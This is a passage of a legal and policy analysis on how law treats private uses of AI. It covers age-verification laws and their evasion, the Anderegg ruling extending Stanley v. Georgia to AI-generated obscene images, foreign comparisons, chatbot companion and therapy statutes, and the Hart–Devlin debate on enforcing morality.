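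Denmark offered something closer to an experiment when it lifted its ban on obscene writing in 1967 and on pictures in 1969. Recorded sex crimes in Copenhagen fell as pornography became easy to get. The Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky knew that victims might have become less willing to report minor offences, so he surveyed the public and examined how the police handled complaints. He concluded that changed attitudes could explain much of the fall in offences such as indecent exposure, but that sexual offences against children really had declined. He suspected that some potential offenders were using pornography instead.

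The Danish figures are decent evidence against the prediction that legalising pornography would greatly increase sex crime, but much weaker evidence that pornography prevents it. Kutchinsky studied one city, without comparing it to a similar city that had kept its ban, at a time when sexual behaviour, policing and family life were all changing. Recorded rape did not fall in the same way. The magazines and films of 1969 were also very different from today's unlimited free video, or from software that generates whatever its user describes.

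Half a century after *Miller*, researchers still have not established whether banning obscenity for adults reduced sexual violence. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) cites meta-analyses that associate pornography with sexual aggression and economic studies that plausibly link it to more sex crimes, along with work that disputes the connection. Evidence about children is mostly correlational, because researchers cannot ethically expose them to pornography experimentally.

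### Age checks

American legislators have since returned to protecting children, for whom Brennan thought the state's case might be stronger. Their new laws are tool rules because they bind the website, not the visitor. The Texas law requires commercial sites to check that every visitor is an adult if at least a third of the material on the site is sexual content "harmful to minors".

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", as SCOTUSblog quotes him. He concluded that any burden on adults was therefore incidental, so the law had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which it did. The majority rejected an even more lenient standard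 for Texas because legislators might use child protection as a pretext for suppressing speech that adults have a right to see.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented with two colleagues. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* argues that the majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Court's own decisions on earlier internet laws. The ruling is also in some tension with *Butler*, because adults in Texas can still see material unfit for children but must now prove their age first. How much privacy they lose depends on the method. In Louisiana, which started the trend in January 2023, a site could confirm that a visitor was over 18 without identifying them. States that followed tended to require an identity document, other personal data or a face scan.

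By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers could compare states with and without them.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data and a method called synthetic control. For states that adopted a law, they estimated what searches would have looked like without it, using states that had no law but had followed similar trends beforehand. They registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions. Over the three months after a law took effect:

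| Search term | Change from the estimate without a law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, the largest site that complied | −51% |
| XVideos, the largest site that did not | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

A VPN (virtual private network) makes a user appear to be in another location. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same figures for the two sites and VPNs.

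Each percentage is relative to that site's own starting level, so the rise for XVideos does not cancel out the fall for Pornhub. The study tracked searches, not visits, though the two were strongly correlated for both sites. Google locates people by their internet address, so anyone using a VPN could be missing from their home state's figures. Pornhub mostly complied by blocking whole states, so the study measures the effect of losing a popular site more than the effect of having to show an ID.

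Brown and colleagues got around some of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people, whose location the researchers knew regardless of VPN use. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the laws. Another 30 continued on sites that did restrict access, apparently through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that had not complied, and only 10 disappeared. The researchers inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites, and the panel missed private browsing windows, which many people presumably use for pornography.

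Much of this leakage came from weak enforcement against companies abroad. XVideos belongs to a Czech firm, which seems to have expected that American states would struggle to punish it. The economists point out that checking users' ages on the phone or computer itself could make VPNs less useful but would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the rules.

Neither study shows whether the laws protect children. The search data cannot be broken down by age, and the browsing panel contained only adults. The panel's indirect evidence about children conflicts. Adults under 25 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, partly because they seemed to use VPNs more, but viewing on family computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without. The only reduction measured so far, the 10 hours, was in viewing by adults, who were legally entitled to watch.

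## Does the right to possess obscene material at home cover what a person makes with AI?

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene material at home. In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied that rule to AI-generated images. The right covers keeping the material but not buying or importing it, and no higher court has yet decided whether it covers making it.

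### Films in a desk drawer

Police had a warrant to search Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found little, but they did find three reels of film in a desk drawer, which they watched on a projector in the house. Georgia law then made it a crime to knowingly possess obscene material, whatever the owner meant to do with it, and a jury convicted Stanley.

All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, three of them only because the warrant did not cover the films. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, accepted that states have broad power over obscenity but gave two reasons why that power did not extend to Stanley's case.

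One reason for the ruling in Stanley v. Georgia was freedom of thought. Georgia said it was protecting Stanley's mind from the effects of obscenity. Justice Marshall answered that the state has no business telling a man alone in his own home what to read or watch. The other reason was the privacy of the home, where people have a basic right to be free of unwanted government intrusion.

The two reasons for the right, freedom of thought and the privacy of the home, both protect a reel of film in a drawer at home, but they don't always lead to the same result for AI. If freedom of thought matters most, the right should also protect people while they write or generate something, and perhaps when their files sit on a company's server. Later judges have mostly emphasised the home, and a right based on the home covers what is in the house and little else.

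### No right to buy, carry or import

In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), a trial judge reasoned that if adults may possess obscene material, someone must be allowed to deliver it to them. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the government prosecute a man for selling obscene booklets by mail. But it confirmed that the right to possess such material does not depend on whether the Constitution protects the material itself.

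On the same day, in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs*, the Court let customs officers keep pictures found in a traveller's luggage. He had planned to publish them, but in *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels* (1973) the Court ruled the same way about films that a traveller said were for his own use. In *United States v. Orito* (1973), it let the government prosecute a man who had carried films on a flight from San Francisco to Milwaukee. The majority held that Congress could ban such transport even if the passenger meant to watch the films alone.

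Dissenting in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), Justice Hugo Black complained that *Stanley* might end up protecting only a man who wrote salacious books in his attic, printed them in his basement and read them in his living room. Almost nobody did this at the time, but a person who runs a model on a laptop comes close, since the material never crosses a border or passes through a shop.

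### Real children and imaginary ones

The Court treats sexual images of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it upheld a ban on distributing them, whether or not they were obscene, because making them involves abusing a child. The pictures are a permanent record of the abuse, their circulation adds to the harm, and their sale gives people a reason to make more. The justices also thought the images had almost no value as expression.

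*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to four photographs that police had found in Osborne's home. The majority explained that Ohio hoped to destroy a market that exploited children, not to improve Osborne's mind, and that punishing people who kept the images might reduce demand for them. The distinction matters for AI because it depends on whether the state is protecting the viewer or somebody else.

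In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including a computer-generated one. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because the law did not require the images to be obscene and so covered a great deal of protected expression. The government also could not rely on *Ferber* or *Osborne*, because virtual child sexual abuse material (sexual images of minors made without any real child) does not record a crime against anyone.

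Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene images of minors and does not require that "the minor depicted actually exist". In a report on the act, a Senate committee predicted that realistic virtual images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future. A defendant's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), quote the report in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

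Neither *Stanley* nor *Ashcroft* settled what happens to someone who keeps such an image at home when it is obscene but depicts nobody real.

### The charges against Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin software engineer, is charged with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such material to a child under 16 (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee, 2026). The government concedes that the images do not depict a real child and that it cannot link them to one. Prosecutors therefore could not rely directly on *Ferber* and *Osborne*, and argued instead that the reasons behind those decisions should still apply.

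In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel unanimously agreed with the trial judge. According to the text of the opinion on Law.co, the panel first asked whether the case fell within *Stanley*, and then whether the government had a strong enough reason to override the right.

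The government first argued that the case was about interstate commerce, which *Stanley* does not protect. Federal law punishes possession only if the image, or something used to produce it, has crossed a state or national border. Prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed one and that the software came from the internet.

Lee replied that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept in his house. The government had admitted at the hearing that it would rely only on home possession to prove this count. A link to commerce is usually there to give Congress jurisdiction and has little to do with why the conduct is wrong. Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed a state line too. The trial judge had written that if the commerce element were enough, "Stanley would be a dead letter" (quoted in Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession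 of AI-Generated CSAM*). He was surely right, because almost every computer contains something from another state or country.

The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. It relied on a sentence in a 2008 Supreme Court opinion that contrasted *Stanley* with *Osborne* and mentioned "obscene material involving adults." Lee thought the sentence only described the usual difference between obscenity and images of real abuse. Marshall's reasoning in *Stanley* had depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

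### Four reasons for a ban

Under *Stanley*, compelling reasons might sometimes override the right. Prosecutors offered four such reasons, but the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each one in *Ashcroft*.

**Grooming.** Abusers can show obscene images to children to persuade them to take part in sexual acts. Lee accepted that abusers do this and that realistic AI images might be more dangerous than cartoons. But under *Ashcroft*, the government cannot ban speech for adults because a child might see it, or because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite time. The state can also use a narrower law to punish an adult who shows such an image to a child, as it is trying to do with the transfer charge against Anderegg.

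The government argued that people who look at such images may come to see sex with children as normal. In *Ashcroft* the Court required "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. That left room for new evidence, but Lee found that the government had mostly repeated its arguments from 2002.

The judges looked at some research themselves and called it inconclusive. In a 2021 US Sentencing Commission study, 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child sexual abuse material had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before the offence or alongside it. This shows that many convicted possessors are dangerous, but not that the images made them so. Police may also be more likely to catch people who are committing other offences. The Commission reported in 2012 that most research did not suggest that viewing alone causes people to offend. Both reports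 predate realistic AI images.

Prosecutors argued that banning virtual images would shrink the trade in real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible in 2002, reasoning that if the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing a child when a fictional image would do. That was speculation, and nobody had yet sold convincing substitutes on any scale. Researchers could now test the Court's reasoning, but the Seventh Circuit had no data from such tests.

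**Identification.** Police and prosecutors increasingly struggle to tell AI images from photographs. Someone with real abuse images could claim they are fake, and investigators might spend months looking for a child who does not exist. Technology has strengthened this argument more than the others, but the Court in *Ashcroft* rejected it too, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

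That answer does not fit the 2003 law perfectly, because the 1996 law covered speech that was lawful to sell and display, while the 2003 law covers only obscenity, which is not. The judges could apply *Ashcroft* only by combining it with *Stanley* and treating keeping obscenity at home as the protected activity. This seems a fair reading of the two cases, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it.

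The 2003 Senate report described a rule that would help prosecutors without banning every fictional image. They could bring a case if the child in an image looked virtually indistinguishable from a real one, but the defendant would go free if he could show that nobody had used a real child to make it. This would put the burden of proof on people who may have destroyed their records or never kept any. The rule would not have helped the government against Anderegg, because the government accepts that his images show nobody real.

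### The judges ask for guidance

The panel had misgivings about the result but considered itself bound by precedent. It quoted *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 age-verification case, in which the Supreme Court wrote that its precedents "do not cease to be precedential simply because technology has changed so dramatically".

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by one colleague, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arose. He pointed out that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Sandra Day O'Connor expected computer-generated images to make the ban on real ones nearly impossible to enforce. Clarence Thomas, the only member of the 2002 Court still serving, wrote that if technology ever blocked prosecutions for real abuse images, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech.

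Others have made similar requests. Lyons (2026), at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices could not have imagined AI producing such material on this scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government had 90 days, until November 23, 2026, to ask the Court to hear the case, unless it got an extension or first asked the Seventh Circuit to reconsider.

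The Eighth Circuit had taken a different view of *Ashcroft* ten months earlier. Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, had appealed his conviction for receiving three obscene cartoon images. The judges called his reliance on *Ashcroft* "misplaced", because the 2003 law requires the material to be obscene and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children".

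Read literally, that sentence would have defeated Anderegg's argument too. But the prosecutors in Arkansas charged Seaton with receiving the cartoons, not possessing them, and under *Reidel* and *Orito* there had long been no right to receive obscene material through commerce. Hall and Carpenter did not cite *Stanley* when they asked the Supreme Court to take Seaton's case. They even suggested that the government might have an interest in prosecuting realistic AI images that it lacks for drawings. The two appeals courts therefore disagree in their reasoning but have not given opposite answers to the same question.

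### Making and keeping

The production charge survived because the trial judge refused to extend *Stanley* to making obscene material. Marshall had written only about possession, and the Supreme Court had not recognised a right to produce obscenity in the 55 years since. The Seventh Circuit did not review that part of the decision.

The distinction between producing and possessing obscene material made sense for film. Somebody had to hire performers, shoot the scenes and develop the reels, and Stanley did none of this. With an image generator, one person makes a picture and possesses it almost at once. As the law stands in Wisconsin, he could commit a federal crime by making the picture and then have a constitutional right to keep it at home. Prosecutors there can no longer charge him with possession, which has no minimum sentence, but they can still charge him with production, which carries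 a minimum of five years.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, concludes that generating obscene images of children on one's own machine at home is "not wholly insulated" from prosecution. She considers this reassuring because it means prosecutors have enough tools without a possession charge. But if they can bring a production charge against anyone who generates an image and keeps it, the right to possess obscene material at home gives AI users little protection. It would mainly protect someone who had the image but could not be shown to have made or received it.

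A defendant could argue that the reasons for *Stanley* apply just as well to making obscene material. A man who draws an obscene picture in a notebook is thinking his own thoughts in his own house, and it would be odd if the state could punish him for drawing it but not for keeping the notebook. The cases that narrowed *Stanley* involved selling, shipping and importing, where material might reach other people, and none involved someone who made something at home only for himself.

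Prosecutors could reply that the Supreme Court has called the right "explicitly narrow and precisely delineated", and that it has always let the state punish the step before possession, even when that step was a lone traveller carrying the material in a suitcase. They could add that each new file might later leak. The traveller cases support their position, but those cases were about control over borders and transport, which hardly applies to a picture that never leaves the laptop.

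The result may also depend on where the model runs. If a man uses an online service, the picture is delivered to him over a network, like a parcel, and prosecutors could charge him with receiving it. The copy on the company's server is outside his home. The constitutional protection is therefore strongest for people who run a model on their own machine, who are also the hardest to detect. It is weakest for customers whose provider already holds a copy.

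### When the picture shows a real person

The government's concession also means that *Anderegg* does not address images of identifiable people. In *Ashcroft* the Court did not rule on "morphed" images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered to be sexual. It noted that these affect real children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions over such images, including one for possession in *United States v. Mecham* (2020).

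The usual reasons for banning possession do not fit every morphed image, though. If someone makes one and shows nobody, the image records no abuse and there is no market to destroy. Cavedon argues in *Carnal Knowledge*, a 2025 law review article, that courts have been wrong to explain these bans through harm and economics. He proposes instead that children have a right to intimate privacy, which a person violates simply by looking. This right would cover an AI image that shows an identifiable child nude, but not a picture of a child who does not exist, so it would not change the ruling for Anderegg.

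The same idea could support a ban on secretly making a fake nude of a colleague, although adults' rights are not Cavedon's main subject. The fake uses the colleague's face to make her a sexual object without her consent, and she has an interest in stopping that even if the picture reveals nothing about her actual body.

*Stanley* probably would not decide her case. If the nude is not obscene, the man who made it does not need a special right to possess obscenity. He would argue that the picture is ordinary protected speech, and the state would have to show that her privacy justifies a ban. Unlike Georgia in 1969, the state could at least say it was protecting someone other than the man himself.

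### What the model learned from

An image of a nonexistent child may still have some connection to real children. According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, image models are trained on existing pictures, so their output "is not created in a vacuum". PACT is an advocacy group that wants the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision.

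Lee raised the point in his concurrence, although the government had not. He cited research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, and suggested that demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones to train on. If so, *Osborne*'s argument about markets would apply again.

The strength of this argument depends on the model. Developers built their largest datasets by collecting pictures from the web automatically. Abuse images got in because nobody removed them, not because a developer bought them, and a person using the finished model at home does not obviously create demand for more. The argument is stronger against someone who gathers real abuse images to train a model. But that person already possesses real images, which *Osborne* lets the state punish.

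The victims could also claim that each use of such a model exploits the record of their abuse again. A court would then have to decide how much a few hundred pictures contributed to a model trained on an enormous number of others. It would probably need expert evidence on the particular model, and Lee acknowledged that the record in *Anderegg* was insufficient to settle such issues. If judges accepted the claim regardless of the evidence, it could cover everything the model produced, including landscapes.

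### Stories, role-play and weapons

Justice Marshall's opinion in *Stanley v. Georgia* discussed books as well as films, so the ruling should protect a woman who keeps at home an AI-written story about widowed neighbours, even if a jury would find the story obscene. The PROTECT Act of 2003, the law on images of minors, covers only visual depictions, so it does not apply to text.

Sexual role-play with a chatbot is partly the user's own writing, and freedom of thought is a strong reason to protect it. But under *Reidel*, the *Stanley* right does not include a right to a supplier, so a state could ban companies from offering obscene role-play without violating their customers' *Stanley* rights. *Stanley* restricts only what the state may do to the person at home, so it does not bar rules on AI tools in general, though such rules may conflict with other parts of the First Amendment, especially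 if they cover material that is not obscene.

*Stanley* offers little protection to someone who saves a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, such as directions for spreading a virus. In a footnote, Marshall declined to give an opinion on laws against possessing other kinds of printed or recorded material. His example was a federal law on keeping information that could be used to injure the United States, and he wrote that in such cases "compelling reasons may exist" for overriding the right to possess it. A state that banned keeping the virus directions would be trying to protect other people rather than the reader's mind.

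A ban on such files could still be unconstitutional. Under *Ashcroft*, the government also cannot ban speech on the ground that it might lead to a crime one day, and a biology student may have much the same file as a terrorist. A court would have to weigh a small chance of a very large number of deaths, which no court had to do in the obscenity cases. A law limited to people who intend to use the instructions would be much easier to defend.

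Britain has gone further by making it a crime, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors need not prove that the owner planned an attack, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's Supreme Court considered both making and possessing child pornography in *R v. Sharpe* (2001). Customs officers had seized disks containing stories that Robin Sharpe had written, and police later found photographs and more writing at his home. Canadian law banned possession of child pornography, including drawings and some text about imaginary children.

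The court upheld the ban but created two exceptions. One covers writing or pictures that a person creates alone and keeps to themselves, strictly for personal use. The other covers certain recordings that people make of their own lawful sexual activity and keep private. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin had in mind material such as a teenager's diary or sketches, where a ban would intrude deeply into private thought and do little for safety. The exceptions also apply to the offence of making the material. Three judges would have upheld the law without exceptions.

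*Sharpe* is therefore more protective than *Stanley* of someone who makes an image and keeps it, but less protective of someone who acquires fictional material that another person made. A Canadian who shared an image, or intended to, would lose the exemption.

The Canadian judges' wording is hard to apply to AI. A man who types a description has arguably not created the picture "alone", since a company trained the model and thousands of artists and photographers supplied the examples. But nobody else took part in making that particular picture or knows that it exists. The judges also assumed that such private creations carried little risk, but they were not thinking of realistic images that a person with no skill could make by the hundred.

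McLachlin accepted weaker evidence of harm than the American justices required a year later. The Canadian government also argued that such material encourages offenders and helps them to groom children. She required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof, and upheld most of the ban on that basis.

Britain does not make an exception for people who create material for themselves. Since 1994, a computer-made image that looks like a photograph has counted as a "pseudo-photograph" under the Protection of Children Act 1978. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five, even if the child is imaginary. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also made it a crime to possess pornographic drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images of children, real or imaginary, if they are also obscene or grossly offensive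 and have certain sexual content. The maximum sentence is three years. None of these offences applies to text alone.

Possessing fictional images of adults can also be illegal. A 2008 Act bans possession of "extreme" pornography, such as images of life-threatening sexual violence, if a reasonable viewer would think the people in it were real. A convincing AI picture can meet that test even if the people in it don't exist.

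When the British government consulted on banning the drawings and cartoons in 2007, it acknowledged it knew of no specific research on whether fantasy images lead to offences against children. Police and child protection groups believed they did, and Parliament passed the ban with much less evidence than the US Supreme Court had required in *Ashcroft*.

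## Which private uses of AI are restricted now, and on what grounds?

Few laws prohibit private uses of AI by adults. Those that do mostly protect other people, such as a colleague depicted in a fake nude. When legislators want to protect children, or adults from their own choices, they usually regulate the provider instead of the user. Hardly any rules rest on moral disapproval alone, and American courts disagree about whether such disapproval can justify a law.

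| Ground | Example | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to someone else | England and Wales: no making a fake nude of an adult without consent | The user |
| Protection of children | California: regular break reminders for minors who use companion chatbots | The provider |
| Protection of adults from themselves | Illinois: no AI therapy without a licensed professional | The provider and the therapist |
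| Moral disapproval | Ohio (a bill): no legal marriage to an AI system | Nobody, since the state only withholds recognition |

Legislators often have several reasons at once, so sorting laws this way takes some judgment.

### Harm to someone else

The English offence applies to the user because he is the one who wrongs his colleague. The American ban on obscene images of minors also applies to the user, but its ground is less clear when the child does not exist. The judges in *Anderegg* found the link to real victims too weak, and without that link, the main argument for punishing a man who keeps such a picture at home is that the picture is depraved.

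The EU's AI Act also aims at harm to others. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of practices, to which the EU has now added nudification. For instance, a company may not scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, or exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. Manipulation is banned only if the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

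Article 5 covers using these systems as well as selling them, but the Act's exclusion for personal, non-professional use applies here too. Suppose a man buys a program that scrapes strangers' faces from the web and uses it as a hobby to identify people he passes in the street. The company that sold it to him has broken the Act. The exclusion covers the man, though data protection law may still apply to him. He would lose the exclusion if he did the same thing for his employer.

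### Children and companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Whether it covers general-purpose chatbots is less clear, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which of their products fall under the law.

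All the duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the platform available in California. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. These duties protect adults as well as children.

Operators have additional duties when they know a user is a minor. They must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. The wording does not seem to cover sexual role-play in text unless the chatbot directly tells the child to do something. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, the law does not require age checks.

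Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law sets no limit on what users may ask for or how long they may talk.

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a person. In June 2026 the legislature passed a much stricter bill. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), it forbids companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. The fines would apply to companies, not to teenagers who get around the ban.

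The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbot companies to check every user's age and make it a crime for them to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. Congress had not enacted it by June 2026, when the House passed its own package on children's online safety. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences between the two chambers left the outcome unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators called the House package "toothless". Other senators introduced more bills that summer, including the SAFE KIDS Act, which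 would also regulate chatbot providers.

Banning chatbots for children affects adults too, because a company has to find out who is a child. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that this burdens adults very little. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the owner must fence because it attracts children. He would require everyone to open an account and prove their age. He writes that people want anonymity because they fear retaliation or ostracism, and that they have no reason to fear ostracism by a robot.

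Thayer's argument overlooks the records of what people tell chatbots. People tell them about illnesses, affairs and debts, and an account in the user's own name makes it easier for a hacker, a spouse's lawyer or the police to connect those conversations to that person. Age checks could use less identifying methods, but Thayer's proposal starts with an account in the user's name.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and complained that many simply copy age checks and blanket bans from social media laws. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that companies have sought wording in such laws that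 would exempt some of their key products.

### Therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support tasks. They may not use it to make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it writes. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

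A person in Illinois can still legally ask a general chatbot to act as a therapist. The provider's legal position is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether answering counts as offering therapy. The law can still reduce users' choices. Ash, an app designed for mental health support, stopped serving users in Illinois, while general chatbots stayed available. If people who wanted Ash used a general chatbot instead, the law may have led some of them to use a product with fewer safeguards.

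The law is paternalistic in that it removes an option some adults want. Its defenders can reply that it works like any other professional licence. Patients have trouble judging a therapist's competence, especially when they are ill, and the state already stops unlicensed humans from selling therapy. That is a good reason to forbid a company to call its chatbot a therapist, but a weaker reason to forbid offering an accurately described chatbot to an adult who cannot afford a human therapist. Utah adopted a lighter rule in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars providers from selling users' identifiable health information.

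### Companionship between an adult and a machine

Some legislators object to AI companionship itself. As first written, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to develop an emotional relationship with a person. The offence would have been in the same class as second-degree murder, with a minimum sentence of 15 years. The ban would have applied even if the system's users were contented adults, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone was harmed.

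The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, opposes such bills. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that a ban on "emotional support" directly regulates the tone and content of a chatbot's answers. The phrase is also so broad that it arguably covers a chatbot telling a student not to worry about a failed exam.

Ohio's HB 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny legal recognition to marriages between a person and an AI system. People could still hold a private ceremony and call a chatbot their spouse. Supporters can defend the bill on practical grounds, since a legal spouse might inherit property or make medical decisions, but it also reflects a view about what marriage is.

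### A right to compute

Montana has gone in the opposite direction. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources, including AI software, for lawful purposes. Any state or local restriction on that ability that infringes rights to property or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This test is essentially strict scrutiny, which courts would otherwise apply to only some of these restrictions. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators to copy, adopted a model act with the same test. Legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have introduced their own proposals.

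The act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. All of these involve effects on other people. The deepfake example refers to distribution, so a ban on making a deepfake and keeping it would need a separate justification.

If Montana made it a crime to generate a certain kind of picture at home, prosecutors could argue that doing so was no longer among the "lawful purposes" the act covers. But any ban could avoid the act's test this way, leaving the act with almost no effect, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading. The act also does not bind Congress, and Montana's legislature can amend it like any other statute. A constitutional amendment, which some New Hampshire legislators have proposed, would be harder to undo.

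Montana's list of compelling interests does not mention public morality. Whether morality can justify a law about private conduct is a much older dispute.

### Hart and Devlin

In 1957 a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. The committee wrote that some private morality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked that principle in a lecture in 1959, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a version of it in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963).

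Devlin argued that a society needs shared moral ideas as well as a government. If those ideas decay, the society may fall apart, so it can protect them with criminal law just as it protects itself against treason. He therefore thought no private conduct was in principle beyond the law's reach. To identify the shared morality, a legislator should ask what an ordinary person on a jury would think after discussion. The public had to feel real disgust at the conduct, not just dislike, before the law could punish it. Even then, the law should respect privacy as far as possible and tolerate whatever society could safely tolerate.

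He also pointed out that English law did not let people consent to their own murder or to a serious assault. He argued that if the law existed only to protect people from others, the victim's consent should be a defence.

Hart replied that this confused two reasons for a law. A legislature can refuse to accept consent because it wants to protect people from their own bad decisions. That is paternalism, and it doesn't require punishing anything merely because it is immoral. Hart accepted more paternalism than the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that only harm to others justified coercion. Hart thought people often choose under pressure or without adequate reflection, so he could support laws against selling dangerous drugs even to adults.

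His main objection was that Devlin had no evidence that moral change destroys societies. Societies have changed their sexual morality many times without collapsing. Devlin could avoid this objection by defining a society as its current morality, but then his warning that moral change would destroy a society would mean only that its morality might change.

A Devlin supporter might say that private immorality harms others because knowing about it distresses them. Hart answered that if this distress counted as harm, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded. He accepted laws against public indecency because they protect people from seeing it rather than from knowing about it.

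Hart's argument is stronger, but his concession on paternalism matters for AI. A legislator who finds chatbot romance disgusting can usually claim that it makes people lonelier, which turns the dispute into one about evidence. Devlin's supporters can also say that his fear is more plausible for a habit that spreads to hundreds of millions of people than for the private sex lives of a minority. If large numbers of adults gave up human partners for chatbots, birth rates and family life might change. But that is an argument about harm, and its supporters would have to show that chatbots caused the change.

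### *Lawrence* and the sale of sex devices

Parliament adopted Wolfenden's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court cited that history when it struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. Police had entered John Lawrence's apartment after a false report of a man with a gun, and arrested him and Tyron Garner. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the six justices in the majority, held that the Constitution's guarantee of liberty protects private sexual conduct between consenting adults. He adopted the view, from an earlier dissent, that traditional moral disapproval is not enough reason to prohibit a practice.

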